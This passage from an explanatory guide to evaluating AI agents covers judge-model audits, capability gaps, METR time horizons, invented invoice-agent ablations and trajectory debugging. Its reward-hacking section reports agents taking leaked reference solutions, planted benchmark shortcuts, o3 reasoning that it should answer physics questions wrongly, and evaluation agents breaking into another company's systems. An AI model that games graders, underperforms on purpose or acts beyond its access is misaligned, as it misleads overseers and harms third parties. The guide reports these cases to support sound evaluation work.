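A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. With three categories instead of two, the people agreed on 31 runs, and the judge models matched them on all 31. That is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight runs that people found hard to classify. Even on the clear cases, a judge with a 9% error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting all 31 right.

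An audit can also correct a score. Suppose a judge passes 80 of the invoice agent's 100 runs. A bookkeeper checks 20 of the passes and 20 of the failures, and finds that 2 of the passes and 5 of the failures are wrong. The corrected success rate is

0.80 × 18/20 + 0.20 × 5/20 = 0.77

The wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out, as they do with ShellBench's judge. They may not cancel out for another agent, so the sample should include runs from every agent in the comparison.

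### Passing without doing the work

An agent sometimes finds a shortcut even when the tasks and the grader seem sound. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent pursues the score without doing the intended work. Luo and colleagues had judge models examine 3,810 successful runs from five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent bypassed the work, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. They put wrong work that a weak grader had accepted in a separate category.

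The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. They compared models from the same company on tasks that all of those models had passed, except for the last model in each group, which has its own, smaller set.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
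| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Agents most often found the reference solution in the project's record of code changes. Fable 5 passed 13 more tasks than Fable 5.1, but it broke the rules on 12 of those 13. Ranking the models by raw score would have put Fable 5 ahead despite these violations.

The recent falls don't prove that newer models are more honest, because the test settings differed, including access to the code history and the internet. Rates also vary between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 12.8% of tasks, and Fable 5.1 had a higher rate (3.0%) than Fable 5 (1.5%).

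*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a shortcut in each of its machine-learning tasks and measures how often agents take it. Judge models classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. A prompt that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points, so an instruction not to cheat is a weak safeguard.

It is safer to remove the agent's opportunity to take shortcuts. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent can't reach the final test data, and a separate agent calculates the score with standard code. Repairs to a task need testing too. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a reference solution and found that agents could still reach it by another. After each repair, they now repeat the recorded shortcut, then run new attempts and audit any that pass.

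Auditors should judge agents by their actions, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, models read every run, and people check each suspected case against the agent's commands. A case counts only if the commands alone show the agent's purpose.

The consequences can go beyond a wrong score. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems, and METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

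### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous instructions when they control a simulated robot. Among runs on hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the model suspected a test in 19% of single-response runs and 6% of runs in which it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

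If the model behaved more safely because it suspected a test, the test makes it look safer than it would be in ordinary use. But the model may instead have been more careful because the tasks were obviously dangerous, and such tasks may also look like tests. In one run, the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the instruction anyway.

Other evidence is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

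Recognizing a test could also lower a model's ability scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would lead to a penalty.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. *SayDo* found no such remarks in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, but only summaries of that reasoning were available, and the GPT models rarely returned any. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) more directly measures how well models distinguish tests from real use and how easy each benchmark is to recognise. Evaluators can also make their material more realistic, since a mailbox full of messages from "Supplier A" and "Supplier B" is obviously a test.

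### A checklist

An evaluator can make the main checks in this order:

1. Solve each task by hand, using only the instructions and tools that the agent will have. Run the grader on the solution, and on any other solution that a reasonable person might accept.
2. Run an agent that does nothing. If it passes a task, change the task or the grader, or publish its score as a baseline.
3. Read a sample of passes and failures from every agent. Look for shortcuts and leaked answers in the passes, and for wrong keys, unrealistic users and ungraded runs in the failures. Read every task that all the agents fail.
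4. Audit the judge against people who haven't seen its verdicts, and repeat the audit whenever the judge, its instructions or the agents change.

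## Finding out why a model does well on some tasks and fails on others

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That month, the best agent on ShellBench failed 37.5% of its runs at everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant.

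Part of the contrast comes from how people count successes. A model has to find a proof only once, and a computer can check it, so failed attempts waste only time and money. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt would have a 99% chance of proving it at least once in 500 independent attempts. ShellBench counts every failed run. Alpöge also guided the work on the proof, while nobody guided ShellBench's agents. But success also varies widely between kinds of work when the same people count it the same way.

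### OpenAI's results on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do research tasks assigned by the company's staff. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that from August 1 to October 18 agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

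Public software projects show a smaller gap. Sarro (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five coding agents. Projects accepted 82.1% of the documentation changes but 66.1% of those in another category. The kind of task was a dominant factor in acceptance.

Neither comparison proves that the kind of work causes the difference. Monitoring tasks may be shorter than coding tasks, and a project may accept a documentation change more readily because it can't break the program. OpenAI's success rates do fall as tasks get longer. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

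The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided work would have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half.

### Naam's argument against extrapolated horizons

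Naam uses OpenAI's data, along with similar data from Google, to argue that forecasts based on METR's time horizons are badly wrong. He estimates recent models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For the leading model on September 1, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his estimate of about 9 minutes for Google's.

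The gap falls to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google when Naam compares estimates for the same models. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

Under METR's logistic curve, a model can have an internal horizon of 12 minutes and still succeed on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. The last two rows of the table come from fitting this curve to OpenAI's four published rates, using typical lengths of 2.8 hours for the shorter group of tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

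| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough, and the 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend the curve from tasks of hours to tasks of minutes. But it suggests that Naam's conclusion about growth depends heavily on the 80% standard. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but did not become dependable on short ones, so the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's estimate of 131 days, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

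#### The replies

Naam's post lists three objections from critics, one of which is that ECI may not be the best starting point for the comparison. This matters because an error in converting ECI to hours would change every ratio. Nguyen and Fithian showed that the relation between human time and difficulty isn't linear even on METR's own tasks, and nobody has measured it well for 26-hour tasks.

Another objection is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. If 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, no model could succeed on more than 80% of tasks at any length. If 15% of OpenAI's October tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 33. If 30% were impossible, it would rise to 77 minutes. So impossible tasks could account for part of a 33-fold gap, but probably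 not most of it.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46% because "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, the index gives longer tasks more weight, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

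In an outside assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, doubts this explanation because of what has happened at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. OpenAI's use of coding agents has grown about tenfold since July, but its number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This is weak evidence against METR's conclusion, because experiments also need computing power, and researchers can run better experiments without running more of them.

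METR had already cautioned in January against the interpretation of horizons that Naam's targets rely on. Because its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, METR said there was no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean for a three-year project. It also warned that the timelines model from *AI 2027*'s publishers depends heavily on how quickly growth will accelerate, which there is little data on.

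Naam is right that an employer can't use a horizon measured on self-contained tasks to decide how much work to delegate. The evidence that agents are improving slowly at work is weaker. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could bias the trend in either direction. The success rate understates the improvement if they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent.

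### Three explanations for the unevenness

#### Training favours work that software can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. This works best when software can check the result, as Newsroom America noted in its summary of METR's judgment tasks. Developers can also target METR's suite specifically, because its main source of tasks has published descriptions, as *How to game the METR plot* points out.

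OpenAI researchers' complaints fit this explanation. The Rundown AI reports that in interviews the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But by GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights about training, so poor judgment isn't a permanent limitation.

Whether software can check the work explains the gap between proofs and research ideas better than it explains gaps within engineering. Software can test serving code, whereas noticing that a training run has gone wrong seems to call for judgment, yet the success rate was 25% for serving code and 79% for noticing problems in training runs. Perhaps the usual signs of trouble in a training run are obvious, or perhaps a quick test can show that serving code gives correct answers but not that it will stay fast with thousands of users.

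#### A general ability and specific demands

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why ECI can combine many scores into one number. The simplest version of this idea gives each model a single ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance of success. The formula gives the model with the higher θ a better chance at every task, so it can't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 in LOCA-bench's small environments and lost to it in the largest ones. Each model must also have strengths and weaknesses that matter only for certain tasks.

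A shared factor doesn't prove that the abilities are a single ability inside the model. Newer models usually have more training of every kind, so their scores could rise together even if the abilities were separate.

An evaluator can use the general factor to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Suppose models that average about 60% on five benchmarks usually score about 55% on a sixth. If one of them scores 30% on the sixth, the evaluator should look for a cause specific to that benchmark, such as a faulty connection to the harness or a weakness at reading long inputs. A model that scores 30% on all six needs a different investigation, because its low scores aren't limited to one benchmark.

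#### One weak ability can limit a whole task

Suppose the invoice agent finds all the evidence in 50% of runs, plans correctly in 90% and makes the right tool calls in 95%. If the three steps are independent and every run needs all of them, the agent succeeds in 43% of runs (0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95). Perfect tool calls would raise that to only 45%, but finding the evidence in 75% of runs would raise it to 64%. So a model can get much better at one ability without getting noticeably better at the task.

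This suggests an experiment in which researchers train one ability and see whether complete tasks improve.

### Long-context training and agent scores

*Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces about 14,000 training problems with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. In some, the model must find a fact that shares no keywords with the question. In others, it must combine facts from several documents, or solve a maths problem whose numbers are scattered through unrelated text. The model gets a reward only for its final answer.

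Xu and colleagues used these problems to train AgentCPM-Explore, a small agent model with four billion parameters. The training problems supply all the text at once, so the model doesn't have to search for it as an agent would. They then tested the model on GAIA and BrowseComp, two benchmarks that require web searches. The scores below are pass@3, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in three runs.

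| Training | GAIA | BrowseComp | Average of seven long-context tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 66.1% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| 25 steps | 67.7% | 29.0% | 52.9% |
| 50 steps | 70.9% | 34.0% | 54.6% |

The agent gained 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 on BrowseComp, as one would expect if poor use of long inputs had been holding it back. However, most of the improvement on long-context tests came in the first 25 training steps, and most of the improvement on agent tasks came in the next 25, so something else that the training improved, such as general reasoning, may have mattered as much. An agent trained for equally long on short problems would have helped settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

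The gain could also be due to chance. The GAIA percentages fit a set of 127 questions, which would make the gain six questions. A gain of that size would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained model still correctly answered every question the original had. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary because it covers one model and two benchmarks.

Their tests of a related model that had no agent training are better evidence about how abilities overlap. They trained Qwen3-4B for 50 steps on each kind of problem separately.

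| Training problems | Average of seven tests | AA-LCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 35.3% | 48.7% |
| Finding facts | 55.8% | 32.3% | 45.9% |
| Combining documents | 56.4% | 35.0% | 50.3% |
| Scattered maths problems | 56.9% | 36.8% | 50.1% |
| All three | 57.6% | 37.3% | 51.3% |

Each kind of training alone produced more than half the average gain of all three together, which suggests that they strengthen something in common. But training on finding facts lowered scores on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning about long documents, and on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a graph. These drops are only about three points, so they may be due to chance, but an average would hide them.

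### Doing part of the work for the agent

Most evaluators can't retrain a model. They can still look for the limiting ability by doing part of the agent's work and measuring how much its success rate rises. For the invoice task, they could offer three kinds of help:

- Evidence: the relevant messages, including the late invoice and the supplier's correction, go at the top of the agent's instructions. Everything else stays in the mailbox.
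- A plan: a list of steps, such as "Check early April for late invoices" and "Go by the date on the invoice". It names no supplier or amount.
- Correct tool calls: the agent states in words what it wants to do, and a script turns this into a valid call. The script must carry out bad decisions as faithfully as good ones, or it will give away the answer.

Suppose the evaluator tests the agent on 100 mailboxes and adds the help one kind at a time. These success rates are invented.

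| Help given | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| Evidence | 70% | 30 points |
| Evidence and a plan | 80% | 10 points |
| Evidence, a plan and correct tool calls | 95% | 15 points |

Finding evidence looks like the agent's biggest problem and planning like its smallest. But suppose that the plan alone would have raised the success rate to 65%. If the evaluator had started with the plan, planning would have accounted for 25 points and evidence for only 15. The order changes the result because the two kinds of help overlap:

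| What goes wrong without help | Mailboxes | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | – |
| The agent never looks for the late invoice | 15 | Evidence or a plan |
| It misses the correction among similar messages | 15 | Evidence |
| It finds the late invoice but leaves it out because it arrived in April | 10 | A plan |
| It puts an amount in the wrong column | 15 | Correct tool calls |
| Something else | 5 | None of these |

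In the 15 mailboxes where the agent never looks for the late invoice, giving it either the evidence or the plan fixes the failure, so whichever the evaluator gives first gets the credit. When a mailbox has two separate faults, the agent passes only after the evaluator has fixed both, so the help given last gets all the credit.

The best solution is to test all eight combinations of help. The evaluator can then average each kind's gain over the six orders in which the help can be added, which gives 22.5 points for evidence, 17.5 for the plan and 15 for tool calls. This average, called the Shapley value, divides the 55-point improvement fairly but doesn't show how much their effects overlap, so the evaluator should also publish all eight success rates. Someone deciding what to improve may care more about what each kind of help does alone. A written plan that raises success to 65% may be a better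 first step than a new search system that raises it to 70%, because the plan costs almost nothing.

Every combination should use the same 100 mailboxes, and even then a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. It also helps to include a condition that adds text of similar length but no useful information, because any change to a prompt can affect the result.

The task should give the agent the tools and information a person would have had. For a study of work on public software projects, METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes giving agents the code as it stood before the human's change, with the development software already installed, so a failed installation couldn't be mistaken for a failure to program. METR also considered whether the written requests left out necessary context and decided that they didn't, since these projects hold their discussions in public. A request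 inside a company may depend on a conversation that the agent never saw.

### Finding the error that decided a run

Tests that give the agent extra help show which abilities limit it across many runs. To learn what went wrong in one run, the evaluator has to read the run's trajectory and find the first decisive error, which is the earliest mistake that sharply lowered the agent's chance of success.

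The mistake that caused a run to fail is often neither the first nor the most visible one. An evaluator can test a suspected error by restoring the environment and conversation to an earlier point and letting the agent continue from there several times. The table shows invented results for a run in which the agent wrongly entered the $540 invoice.

| Point in the run | Successes in 20 continuations |
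|---|---|
| The agent has searched for March invoices and received 20 of 38 matches | 8 |
| It starts reading without fetching the rest | 7 |
| It notices that a regular supplier is missing and fetches the other 18 | 9 |
| It has opened all the messages, including the correction | 9 |
| It writes a list of seven invoices, including the one for $540 | 2 |
| It enters seven rows | 1 |

The decisive error was putting the $540 invoice on the list. Failing to fetch the remaining results was also a mistake, but it made little difference, since the agent succeeded in 8 of 20 continuations from before it and 7 of 20 from after it. The failure becomes visible in the seventh row, but by then the agent was only carrying out its list. To confirm that the list was the cause, the evaluator should remove the invoice from it and continue the run another 20 times. Most of these continuations should succeed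 if the list was the cause, and if they still fail, there is a second problem later in the run.

Rerunning every failure this way would be expensive, so evaluators can label most trajectories by reading them and rerun only a sample. Working backwards from the wrong result is usually quickest. For example, in the LOCA-bench run that reported a false machine fault, evaluators can trace the wrong reading back to the code where the agent first wrote it.

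A label should describe what the agent did, such as "kept the $540 invoice after opening the correction". "Retrieval failure" is a guess about the cause, because the agent may have noticed the correction and misunderstood it. Omissions need their own rule, because a search the agent never made doesn't appear in the trajectory. One option is to label the point where the agent stopped looking for invoices. Two people should label the same sample separately, with "unclear" as one of the choices.

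Evaluators should label some successful runs as well as failed ones. If the agent ignores the second page of results in 30% of its failures and 28% of its successes, that habit probably isn't what makes it fail, however bad it looks in any one trajectory.

### From a symptom to its cause

The same symptom can have several causes, and a careful reading of the trajectory won't always separate them. These tests can help:

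| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds with a small mailbox and fails with a large one | Irrelevant text, more invoices to enter, or a token limit | Add only irrelevant messages, then only qualifying invoices. Count the runs that reach the limit. |
| An invoice is missing from the spreadsheet | The agent never searched for it, searched with the wrong arguments, or read it and left it out | Look for the invoice in the tool results. If it isn't there, run the agent's search again with corrected arguments. |
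| The agent fails even with a correct plan | It carries out the plan badly, the plan is unclear, or a tool is missing | Ask a person to follow the plan with the same tools. |
| Every run of a task fails | The task is too hard for the model, or the task or answer key is faulty | Solve the task by hand and run the grader on the solution. |
| Some runs of a task pass and others fail | The agent's choices vary, or the judge model's verdicts do | Grade the same run several times. If the verdict stays the same, compare where the passing and failing runs diverge. |
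| The agent does well at one kind of work and badly at another | The kind of work, its length, the harness or the standard of grading | Compare tasks that take people equally long, with the same harness and equally strict grading. |

OpenAI could investigate its gap between monitoring and serving code with the comparison in the last row. It could pick monitoring and serving-code tasks that each take a person about two hours, then check that both came with complete instructions. If the gap remained, engineers could write the plan for some of the serving-code tasks and supply the relevant existing code for others. A large gain from the plan would suggest that the agents can write serving code but don't know how to approach the task. Better instructions might fix that without a new model.
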